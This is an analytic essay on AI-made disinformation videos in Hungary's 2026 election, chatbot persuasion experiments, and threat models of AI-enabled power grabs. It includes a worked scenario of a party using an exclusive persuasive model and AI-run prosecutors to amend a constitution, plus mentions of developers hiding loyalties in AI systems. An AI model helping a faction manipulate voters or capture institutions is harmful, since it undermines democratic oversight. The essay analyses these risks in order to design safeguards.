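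| Video | Published by | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon-style attack on Tisza, October 2025 | NEM | 28 million |
| Péter Magyar announces pension cuts in words he never spoke, October 2025 | Fidesz's campaign chief | 500,000 |
| Magyar and an ally drag a young man off to the army, October 2025 | NEM | 10 million |
| A "Tisza Santa Claus" brings a family harmful gifts, December 2025 | NEM | 17 million |
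| Ursula von der Leyen phones Magyar with orders, February 2026 | Viktor Orbán and NEM | 1.8 million and 3.7 million |
| A girl waits for her father, whom soldiers execute, February 2026 | Fidesz and its Budapest branch | 818,000 and 700,000 |
| Hungarians abroad laugh about voting for Fidesz, February 2026 | Site linked to the Democratic Coalition | 141,000 to 330,000 for each of six videos |

A video's play count greatly overstates how many people saw it. The Santa video had 17 million plays, more than twice Hungary's 8.1 million voters, and Facebook's advertising records show that it reached at least 1.9 million different users.

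Much of this reach was paid for. NEM spent over 1.5 million euros on Facebook and YouTube promotion between mid-June and October 2025, more than any other political organisation in the EU, according to The Sun Malaysia. Facebook's owner, Meta, banned political advertising in the EU that October, but usually removed NEM's advertisements only after they had run. In the district near Budapest where the justice minister was standing, two anonymous pages bought 473 advertisements for war videos. Four of the videos drew about 200,000 plays each in a district of 76,000 voters.

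EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief based on the work of the fact-checking site Lakmusz, finds that most of the AI videos were easy to recognise and unlikely to deceive. Fidesz relied more on real footage, cut to change its meaning. In one clip, a Tisza politician appears to call for conscription because the editor removed the start of a sentence in which he said the opposite. EDMO also found that Russian operations reached far fewer people than domestic disinformation did.

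In a telephone survey of 1,000 Hungarians in late March, 73 percent had seen political videos they believed to be AI-made or manipulated. Among those, 52 percent had at some point been unsure whether a video was real, and 37 percent had believed one and later learned it was fake. The 37 percent excludes anyone who was fooled and never found out. Tisza supporters were more likely than Fidesz supporters to have noticed such videos (88 percent compared with 53 percent). Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer of them or recognised fewer of those they saw.

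The main international observers came from ODIHR, the election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) records a well-run election day but an unfair campaign. On the main public television channel, the government and Fidesz together got about 65 percent of news airtime, mostly neutral or positive, while Tisza got 29 percent, mostly negative. The election commission received 62 complaints about social media, 14 of them about a single AI video. The media regulator did not report accepting any. Facebook did not answer ODIHR's request for a meeting.

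Observers can judge whether a campaign was fair without knowing how many votes the videos changed. They said less about who ran the anonymous accounts. TikTok told ODIHR that it had removed a network of 107 accounts in Hungary that attacked Tisza and another of 45 accounts in Ukraine that attacked politicians including Orbán. Lee and Roache (2026), in *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary’s Orbán*, identified 34 more anonymous accounts working for Orbán's side.

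### Why Fidesz still lost

Krekó, Demény and colleagues argue in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that the AI campaign was only partly successful. They note that 90 percent of those surveyed found such videos entirely unacceptable in politics. They also think voters had tired of government disinformation and had heard advance warnings about it. For the first time, Orbán faced an opponent who was more trusted than he was and who could rebut him directly.

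Magyar's appeal and voters' discontent are a more convincing explanation than voters' rejection of deepfakes, because people who reject deepfakes in a survey can still be swayed by them. Voters worried more about prices and public services than about Ukraine. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), the report of PACE's observers, cites a study of almost 900 political accounts in which Fidesz politicians posted much more than Tisza's candidates but drew fewer reactions. Tisza relied on Magyar's own videos and on rallies across the country.

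Fidesz might have won even fewer votes without the videos, so its defeat does not show that they had no effect. The party had more money, more channels and fewer scruples than its rivals, but it had no advantage in AI, since any party could have bought similar tools.

### What persuasion experiments measure

Experiments can measure persuasion because they have a control group, which an election lacks. In the largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group. In a follow-up a month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

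Conversations with a model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short message written by the same model. Filling the conversation with facts worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

These results suggest that a faction would gain little from having the biggest model. Training with ten times as much computing power added only 1.6 points. Training a second model to pick the most persuasive replies raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial one. Rivals could copy that method cheaply. But the newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, and far more capable ones may not follow the same trend.

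AI does not clearly outperform people at persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment on immigration with 5,198 participants. A chatbot's effect fell from 0.36 scale points to 0.21 over five weeks, with no detectable difference from human persuasion at either time. But a chatbot can hold millions of conversations at once, far more than any team of canvassers.

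A study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, came closer to real elections than research on attitudes to issues. Chatbots moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland they shifted opposition voters by about 10 points. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so researchers cannot simply convert a shift in opinion into a number of votes.

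A rough calculation shows how much depends on reach and timing. Suppose a conversation moves 10 percent of the people who have it to a new candidate, and 40 percent of that effect survives until election day. If a tenth of voters have the conversation, the candidate gains

0.10 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.4 percent of the vote.

A campaign would have to reach 95 percent of voters to gain 3.8 points, which was Georgescu's lead over third place. If it reached them on the last day, before the effect faded, 38 percent would be enough. Both figures understate the reach needed, because participants in experiments are paid to concentrate and usually hear only one side, while real voters scroll past messages and hear the other party's replies.

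Investigators also struggle to find an effect this small afterwards. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, too large to detect a gain of 0.4 points. Platform data could show who saw a video, but TikTok and Facebook show political videos to users who already like them. If those users then vote for the candidate, it is hard to tell whether the video persuaded them or they would have done so anyway.

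### Annulling a fair vote or accepting a manipulated one

The Venice Commission wants courts to annul only if the consequences are less harmful than letting the result stand. Let *p* be the probability that manipulation changed the outcome, *F* the harm of annulling a fair vote, and *M* the harm of accepting a manipulated one. Annulment is then the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two harms are equal, a court should annul when *p* exceeds 50 percent. If annulling a fair vote is three times as harmful, the threshold is 75 percent. *F* should normally weigh more, because voters need to trust that their vote is final, and they can remove a bad winner at the next election.

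A supermajority weakens that second reason. A party that can rewrite the electoral law and the constitution may deprive voters of a fair chance to correct the mistake, which makes *M* much larger. If *M* is three times *F*, the threshold falls to 25 percent. The meaning of "outcome" also changes, because manipulation that could not have decided who governs might still have supplied the last few seats needed to amend the constitution. Judges can annul the result in single districts, so they could order new votes only there.

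But a lower threshold for annulling an election is dangerous where the governing party has chosen the judges. Fidesz spent the 2026 campaign alleging that Brussels and Kyiv were interfering for Tisza, and TikTok had in fact removed a network in Ukraine that attacked Orbán. If the law had required only a one-in-four chance that interference changed the result, judges loyal to Fidesz could have cited that network to annul its defeat. Giving the decision to parliament would not help. Norway's constitution lets two thirds of the sitting parliament order a new election after an extraordinary event, such as a cyberattack, has kept many people from voting. A party with a supermajority could abuse a broader version of that power to stay in office.

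An outside court would be harder to capture, but no European court can annul a national election, and the evidence does not supply *p*. Judges can more reliably determine who broke which rule, how much money or how many fake accounts were involved, and how narrow the result was. The Romanian authorities had a case worth hearing on those questions, and a public hearing would have tested it. Regulators can also act on hidden sponsors and fake accounts before the vote, when a mistake does less harm.

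This approach fails if the party breaks no rule. It could label its chatbots, declare its spending and still persuade far more voters than its rivals could, and a court would have no irregularity to weigh. The Venice Commission has called for laws that give all parties a minimum of access to AI tools for their campaigns, which would partly address this problem. Judges could then establish a breach if rivals were shut out, without knowing why anyone voted as they did. But a country would need to pass such a law before the party controlled its parliament.

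## A faction that meets the amendment threshold with AI: a worked scenario

No party has yet used an AI advantage to win the seats it needs to amend a constitution. If one did in an EU member state, it could probably adopt its amendments in about three weeks. In 2018 the Court of Justice halted Poland's purge of its Supreme Court more than three months after the Commission's first letter, which was a fast response. A state that earned enough from AI to replace its EU funds would also have less to fear if the EU froze them.

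### How AI could help an elected leader

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. They note that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that outperform the best human experts could do this work instead. Leaders could then replace staff with systems that obey only them, developers could hide loyalties in the systems they sell, and a few people could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves.

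Much of the paper concerns military coups, but it also covers elected leaders who remove checks from inside the system. In one invented example, a head of state takes over all advanced AI development on security grounds and reserves the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides with finely targeted messages. He monitors the population and sues selected opponents. He also stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and uses it to justify emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves parliament. Staging the attack would be a crime, but a party with a supermajority could give itself the same powers by amending the constitution instead.

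In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but have been less robust against leaders who remove checks one by one. He suggests Hungary as perhaps the best recent example. He argues that AI would give such leaders a strategic advantage if they could deny comparable systems to their opponents, and would free them from having to persuade a broad coalition of officials and supporters, some of whom have scruples.

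Forethought worries most about replacing officials in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. It adds that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use, so cheap AI labour could let them enforce ordinary laws selectively against opponents. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) offers some support for these concerns. It examines six systems already in use in countries ranging from the United States to China, and finds that those under executive control, especially in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. Six cases are too few to show how common this is.

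The paper's main safeguard, training AI systems to follow the law, would stop them from helping with a military coup but works poorly against lawful capture. A valid amendment is lawful, and it can change the law that the systems follow. The paper concedes that some dangerous steps are legal and also proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests. That rule would be hard to apply here, because drafting amendments for the governing majority is ordinary work for a justice ministry.

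### Hadshar's gradual version and the objections

Hadshar later put more weight on slower changes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, she described a future United States that still holds elections. In her scenario, AI systems run by large technology companies help parties choose candidates. Nobody has a job, so voters back whoever offers the best government payments, while a small group decides foreign policy, investment and what information people receive.

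Part of her argument is that a government that taxes workers has a reason to keep them healthy and productive. Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that states living on income from AI would not need people for revenue, much as some oil states do not. Hadshar puts oil's share of state revenue at roughly 30 percent in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived or because its share stayed low, but there are too few examples here to tell which.

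Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that retired and unemployed people keep the vote although they produce little, and that nobody would willingly give up rights that took decades to win. Hadshar agreed that the United States was unlikely to abolish the vote, but replied that people can keep voting while losing influence over who stands and what they know about the candidates. That is plausible, but it makes her claim harder to test, since such a country could look democratic by every formal measure.

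A better objection comes from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which notes that concentrated power is not the same as permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the means of correction would fail. Hungarian voters removed Fidesz after 16 years. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours, also concedes that laggards might catch up with the leading developer, and that voters, regulators and the media might keep power spread out. Some experiments have found AI more persuasive than people and others have found no clear difference, but rivals can copy the methods that work. So any scenario has to assume an AI advantage larger than anyone has yet demonstrated. The remaining question is whether outsiders could correct the result.

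### Party A with an AI advantage

Suppose Party A's country belongs to the EU and has an economy the size of Hungary's. The country and its election are invented. The speeds come from real cases, and the rest is inferred from how European bodies treated Hungary and Poland.

Party A begins the campaign with 42 percent support, which would give it 39 of the 60 districts and 17 list seats. Those 56 seats would let it govern but not amend the constitution. An AI developer then gives the party exclusive access to a model far more persuasive than any its rivals can buy. Forethought observes that companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, so this gap would not require a secret laboratory.

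The party labels its chatbots, declares its spending and tells no lies. In the last week its chatbots talk to 60 percent of voters, and one in ten of those voters switches to Party A:

0.60 × 0.10 = 6 percent of the vote.

Party A wins 48 percent of the vote and, against a divided opposition, 67 of the 100 seats. Both assumptions are generous, but the model only has to sway 6 percent of voters because the electoral system turns 48 percent of the vote into a supermajority.

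Before the election, the party also has the model read every judgment and opinion on captured states, then draft amendments that avoid what European bodies have already condemned.

| What got other governments into trouble | What Party A does |
|---|---|
| Hungary and Poland retired judges early | Keeps all nine constitutional judges and adds a separate chamber of seven for disputes over elections and amendments |
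| Poland broke its own rules on appointments | Fills the new chamber by the simple majority the constitution already requires |
| Slovakia challenged the primacy of EU law | Leaves EU law out of the text |
| Hungary stigmatised a minority | Leaves social policy alone |
| Hungary failed to protect EU money from corruption | Leaves auditors and procurement rules alone |

The rest of the package moves 20 list seats to the districts, redraws the map and raises the amendment threshold to 80 votes. It also lets the prime minister's office use an AI system to run the routine work of prosecutors and the election commission. The EU's AI Act treats many such systems as high-risk and provides for human oversight, but a few loyal officials could do the overseeing.

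Replacing prosecutors and election officials with AI systems would also hurt outside bodies, which would have fewer allies inside the state. In Poland, judges who resisted the government helped the Court of Justice. Prosecutors and election officials could also resist, by leaking documents or refusing instructions.

### Three weeks against months and years

Party A publishes its package on day 0 and adopts it on day 21. That pace does not require AI. Hungary's parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment 21 days after the government published the draft, by 139 votes to 6 with Fidesz boycotting, according to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). El Salvador's parliament took less than four hours in 2025. AI would help Party A have a large, consistent package, with few provisions obviously open to legal challenge, ready on the first day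 of the new parliament.

| Step | Days | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament adopts an amendment | 21 | Hungary, 2026, from published draft to vote |
| Venice Commission publishes an urgent text | 45 | Report on annulled elections, 2025, from request |
| Court of Justice issues an interim order | 109 | Polish Supreme Court, 2018, from the Commission's first letter |
| Venice Commission adopts an ordinary opinion | 137 | Hungary's Fifteenth Amendment, 2025, from request |
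| Council freezes EU money | 232 | Hungary, 2022, from the Commission's formal notification |
| Court of Justice rules by fast track | About 290 | Hungarian judges' retirement, 2012, from first letter |
| Strasbourg court gives its final judgment | About 1,630 | *Baka*, 2016, from his dismissal |
| Court of Justice rules at ordinary speed | About 1,740 | Hungary's LGBT law, 2026, from first letter |
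| Council finds a clear risk under Article 7 | No vote after about 3,000 | Hungary, from the Parliament's proposal in 2018 |

The periods are only roughly comparable because they start from different events, but no outside body in the table finished within 21 days. The Court of Justice generally cannot hear an infringement action until parliament has adopted the amendment. Realistically, an outside body could only limit the damage, for example by suspending the new chamber before it ruled on an election.

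### What each outside body could do

| Body | What it could see | Who could block it | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice Commission | The whole published package | Nobody, if PACE or the Secretary General requests an opinion | Nothing |
| European Commission and Court of Justice | Threats to judicial independence and, less certainly, to democracy | No government | Money, through fines for disobedience |
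| European Commission, over cohesion funds | Failure to respect the Charter when spending EU money | No government | Cohesion payments |
| Council, under the conditionality regulation | Risks to the EU budget | Four states with over 35 percent of the population | EU payments |
| Governments, under Article 7 | The whole package | Six states at the warning stage, one at the next | Voting rights |
| Strasbourg court | Harm to people who bring complaints | Nobody, but they must try the domestic courts first | Nothing |

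After its experience with Hungary, the Venice Commission would probably recognise how the map, the new chamber and the higher threshold worked together. Party A could not prevent the Commission from issuing an opinion, but it could proceed without waiting for it. By day 45 the opinion would serve mainly as evidence for bodies with stronger powers.

The Strasbourg court would have fewer grounds for finding a violation than in *Baka*, because no judge has lost a post. Opposition candidates could argue that the map violates their right to free elections. They would first have to take the case to the new chamber, which could delay them for years.

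The new chamber is Party A's most vulnerable point, because the party picked all seven judges and gave them the cases on which its own power depends. The Commission could argue that this breaches Article 19 and leaves the country with less judicial independence than before. It would not need to rely on the untested claim that an electoral map breaches the Article 2 values.

The Commission could also move faster than it did in 2018. It must normally give a government reasonable time to answer, but the Court accepts short deadlines in urgent cases. Suppose the Commission sent its first letter on day 22, allowed a week for each reply and sued on day 36. If the Court again took 17 days to issue an interim order, Party A would have to suspend the chamber on day 53. No European case has moved this quickly, and the Court would have to accept that waiting would cause irreparable harm. But the treaties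 don't forbid this pace, and other governments would have no vote on whether the case went ahead.

Party A could disobey. A penalty of one million euros a day, like the one Poland faced, would total 365 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of this country's GDP. The Commission could add pressure by withholding cohesion payments over the chamber's lack of independence, as it did over Hungary's courts in 2022. The conditionality regulation would help little, because Party A did not interfere with the bodies that protect EU money.

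### When AI revenue replaces EU funds

Withholding money deters a government when *p* × *L* > *V*, where *p* is the probability of losing the money permanently, *L* is the amount at stake, and *V* is the value of power to the ruling party. With 18 billion euros at stake for Hungary and power worth 10 billion to its ruling party, *p* had to exceed about 56 percent.

Now let *R* be the part of the loss that the government can replace from new AI revenue. The condition becomes

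*p* × (*L* − *R*) > *V*

If *R* is 4 billion euros, *p* has to exceed 71 percent. Once *R* reaches 8 billion, which is 2 billion a year over a four-year term, or about 0.8 percent of GDP, even certain loss is not enough to deter the faction. The real threshold may be lower, because AI revenue also makes office more valuable and so raises *V*.

Two billion euros is only about 1.6 percent of an annual state budget the size of Hungary's. Hadshar hopes that a government's economic dependence on its taxpayers will protect democracy, and worries about a government that no longer has it. Norway stayed democratic with oil at 30 percent of revenue. A government could therefore stop fearing the loss of EU funds, the EU's main source of leverage, long before it stopped needing its citizens' taxes.

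This calculation assumes that outsiders cannot touch the AI revenue. If much of it came from customers in other EU states, those states might be able to threaten it. Let *M* be the AI income they could stop:

*p* × (*L* + *M* − *R*) > *V*

With *R* at 8 billion and *M* at 16 billion, a threat would work once *p* exceeded 38 percent, so the government would be easier to deter than Orbán's. But the EU has no power to close its market to a member's companies because of a constitutional amendment, so *M* is close to zero under present law.

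### Changing one assumption at a time

The state belongs to no union, so it has no cohesion funds to lose, and no foreign court can suspend its new chamber. Other governments could still threaten loans or trade, as they could have done with El Salvador, but they would have no agreed procedure for doing so. A state that wanted to join the EU would be the exception, because the EU could refuse it membership.

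If the state is the leading AI power, outsiders lose most of their leverage. Forethought warns that people who seized power in such a country might come to dominate the rest of the world. The US Constitution would be harder to amend, since an amendment needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then 38 of the 50 states. A faction there might find it easier to capture the courts and leave the text alone. The United States has never ratified the American Convention, so no regional court could give it a binding order. Its allies would also hesitate to punish the country that supplies their chips and AI models.

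**The faction influences its guarantors.** The 80,000 Hours profile describes hypothetical AI-driven lobbying tailored to each member of Congress. In the EU, such lobbying would make little difference to a finding of serious breach, which one friendly government can already prevent. It would matter more in the Commission, because no government can veto an infringement action. Party A might persuade a few commissioners to wait for further reports, and on day 22 a month's delay could be enough. The profile also warns that AI advisers could be subtly biased towards the companies that built them. If Commission officials used Party A's supplier to summarise the package, they could receive a misleading account without anyone lobbying them. An easy precaution would be to check the summary against a second supplier's model.

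Finally, if **the guarantors had comparable AI**, they could translate the package overnight and run past election results through the new map. Within hours they would see that 44 percent of the vote could produce 69 seats. This would reduce the risk that examiners miss how harmless-looking changes combine. But the Venice Commission recognised Hungary's use of cardinal laws within two months in 2011, and its advice changed little. Governments would also keep their right to reply, and ministers would still be reluctant to vote against a fellow member state.

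Comparable AI would help most if the domestic opposition had it before the election. If rivals could answer Party A's chatbots with equally good ones, Party A might never gain the eleven extra seats. Forethought recommends sharing strategic capabilities with the public where that is safe, and otherwise with legislatures and oversight bodies.

### Cyprus

Some external guarantors have had powers that the EU lacks, including the right to act alone. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, its constitution divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots and declared its basic articles unamendable. In the Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey promised to protect the order those articles created. Each reserved the right to act alone if the three could not agree on joint action after a breach, but only to restore that order.

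In November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen constitutional amendments, several of which would have reduced the Turkish Cypriots' share of power. Turkey rejected them, and fighting broke out within weeks. The two sides still dispute whether Turkish Cypriots left the government or Greek Cypriots forced them out. The remaining parliament then passed laws that bypassed the power-sharing rules, and the Supreme Court accepted this in 1964 on grounds of necessity. The ban on amendment had left no lawful way to change a system that was no longer working.

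On 15 July 1974 officers backed by Greece's military government overthrew Makarios, so one guarantor had attacked the order it was supposed to protect. Britain declined to intervene jointly with Turkey. Turkey invaded alone on 20 July, citing the treaty, and the coup's leader resigned three days later. In August Turkey launched a second offensive and took more than a third of the island. Roughly 200,000 people lost their homes, and Cyprus is still divided. The case would support armed guarantees if Turkey had instead restored the constitution and withdrawn after the coup's leader resigned.

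Force removed an illegal government in about a week, faster than any European court could have. But nobody could hold Turkey to the treaty's limited purpose afterwards. Party A's neighbours would have a far weaker case for force, because Party A won an election and followed the amendment rules.

### Bosnia

Bosnia's High Representative could remove Party A's amendment in a day. The office dates from the 1995 Dayton agreement, which ended the Bosnian war and contains the country's constitution. Since 1997 the High Representative has claimed the "Bonn powers" to impose laws and dismiss officials. A council of outside governments and organisations chooses the High Representative.

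High Representatives used these powers to introduce common number plates and to help refugees recover homes that others had occupied. In 1999 one of them dismissed the elected president of Republika Srpska, Bosnia's Serb-majority entity. In 2004 another removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials in a single day. Just after the polls closed in the 2022 election, Christian Schmidt changed the constitution of Bosnia's other entity and its electoral rules.

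These powers can break a deadlock when local politicians cannot or will not. But voters could not remove the High Representative, and dismissed officials had no proper appeal, both of which the Venice Commission criticised in 2005. The arrangement also lets local politicians leave unpopular decisions to an outsider. After three decades, Bosnia's leaders still have not met the conditions for closing the office, although the war and the constitution it produced are part of the reason.

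The office also depends on agreement among its sponsors. Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026, reportedly under American pressure (Ferstl, *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?*, 2026). The council could not agree on a successor in June (Xinhua, *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026). Louis Crishock, an American diplomat, continued the mandate as acting head (Federalna, *Ambasadori UO PIC-a*, 2026). The dispute between the United States and the EU was still unresolved at the end of October (DTT-NET, *Bosnia still without high representative amid USA and EU dispute*, 2026).

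Katić reports in *Diplomatska ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika* that France, Germany and Britain wanted to preserve the Bonn powers. But Šajinović (2026) warns in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći* that a new High Representative without joint backing would have no real power. Christopher Geidt, a British peer, has proposed appointing one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline, according to Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026). A comparable limit in Party A's country would let a guarantor delay an amendment for a fixed time but not write a new one.

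### Stronger designs

**Automatic suspension** would stop EU payments before any vote. The experts whom France and Germany convened in 2023 proposed automatic sanctions after five years of inaction, which would be far too late for Party A. A faster version could suspend money whenever a parliament changed its courts, electoral system or amendment threshold less than 150 days after publishing the draft. Waiting 150 days would give the Venice Commission time for an ordinary opinion. The rule would also be harder to evade than a test of the changes' content, because anyone can count the days.

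The rule would have applied to the Fundamental Law of 2011, but also to the repairs in Tisza's Seventeenth Amendment. The Court of Justice upheld the conditionality regulation because of its link to the budget, so the rule would probably require a treaty change. It also would not deter a government that could replace the money.

A treaty could instead require outside consent before such amendments took effect. This would stop Party A on day 21 regardless of its income. But it would give foreigners a veto over lawful reform, and Cyprus is an example of what can happen when a constitution has no lawful way out of a failed settlement. The party could also try to win over whoever had the power to consent.

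A treaty-based delay looks more promising. Amendments to courts, elections or the amendment threshold would take effect only after the next parliamentary election, held under the old rules. El Salvador had a similar domestic rule, but Nuevas Ideas abolished it. A treaty could prevent this if withdrawing from it took longer than one parliamentary term. No outsider would have to judge whether a change was repair or capture, and rivals would have several years to catch up in AI. However, Forethought fears that the leading developer could extend its lead once AI automates AI research, in which case Party A might win again. The delay would also apply to a reforming government's amendments, so the treaty would need a narrow exception, perhaps for amendments that the main opposition supports.

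External guarantors could use control over **computing power or model access** to reduce Party A's AI advantage directly. A developer could cut off Party A's chatbots or the system running the election commission within hours. Forethought recommends writing limits on government use into AI companies' contracts, because a government cannot change those terms alone. Cutting off access would also reduce *R* if the country's AI income depended on foreign chips or models. Party A could prepare by running a freely available model in its own data centres, though it might lose some of its lead.

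This power raises the problem of mandate again. A company, or the government that regulates it, could threaten to disable another country's administration over a trade dispute rather than to protect that country's constitution. The 80,000 Hours profile warns that measures against one powerful actor can strengthen another. It suggests building data centres in more democracies, which would spread power but also make a cut-off harder to enforce.

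An equal-access rule before elections would avoid much of this. Any developer that supplied a model to one parliamentary party for campaigning would have to offer it to the others on the same day and at the same price. Regulators could enforce the rule by checking contracts and release dates, without measuring how many votes a chatbot changed. Richer parties could still pay for more conversations, so spending limits would have to cover computing power. The rule would apply while Party A still had 42 percent support and could not amend the constitution.
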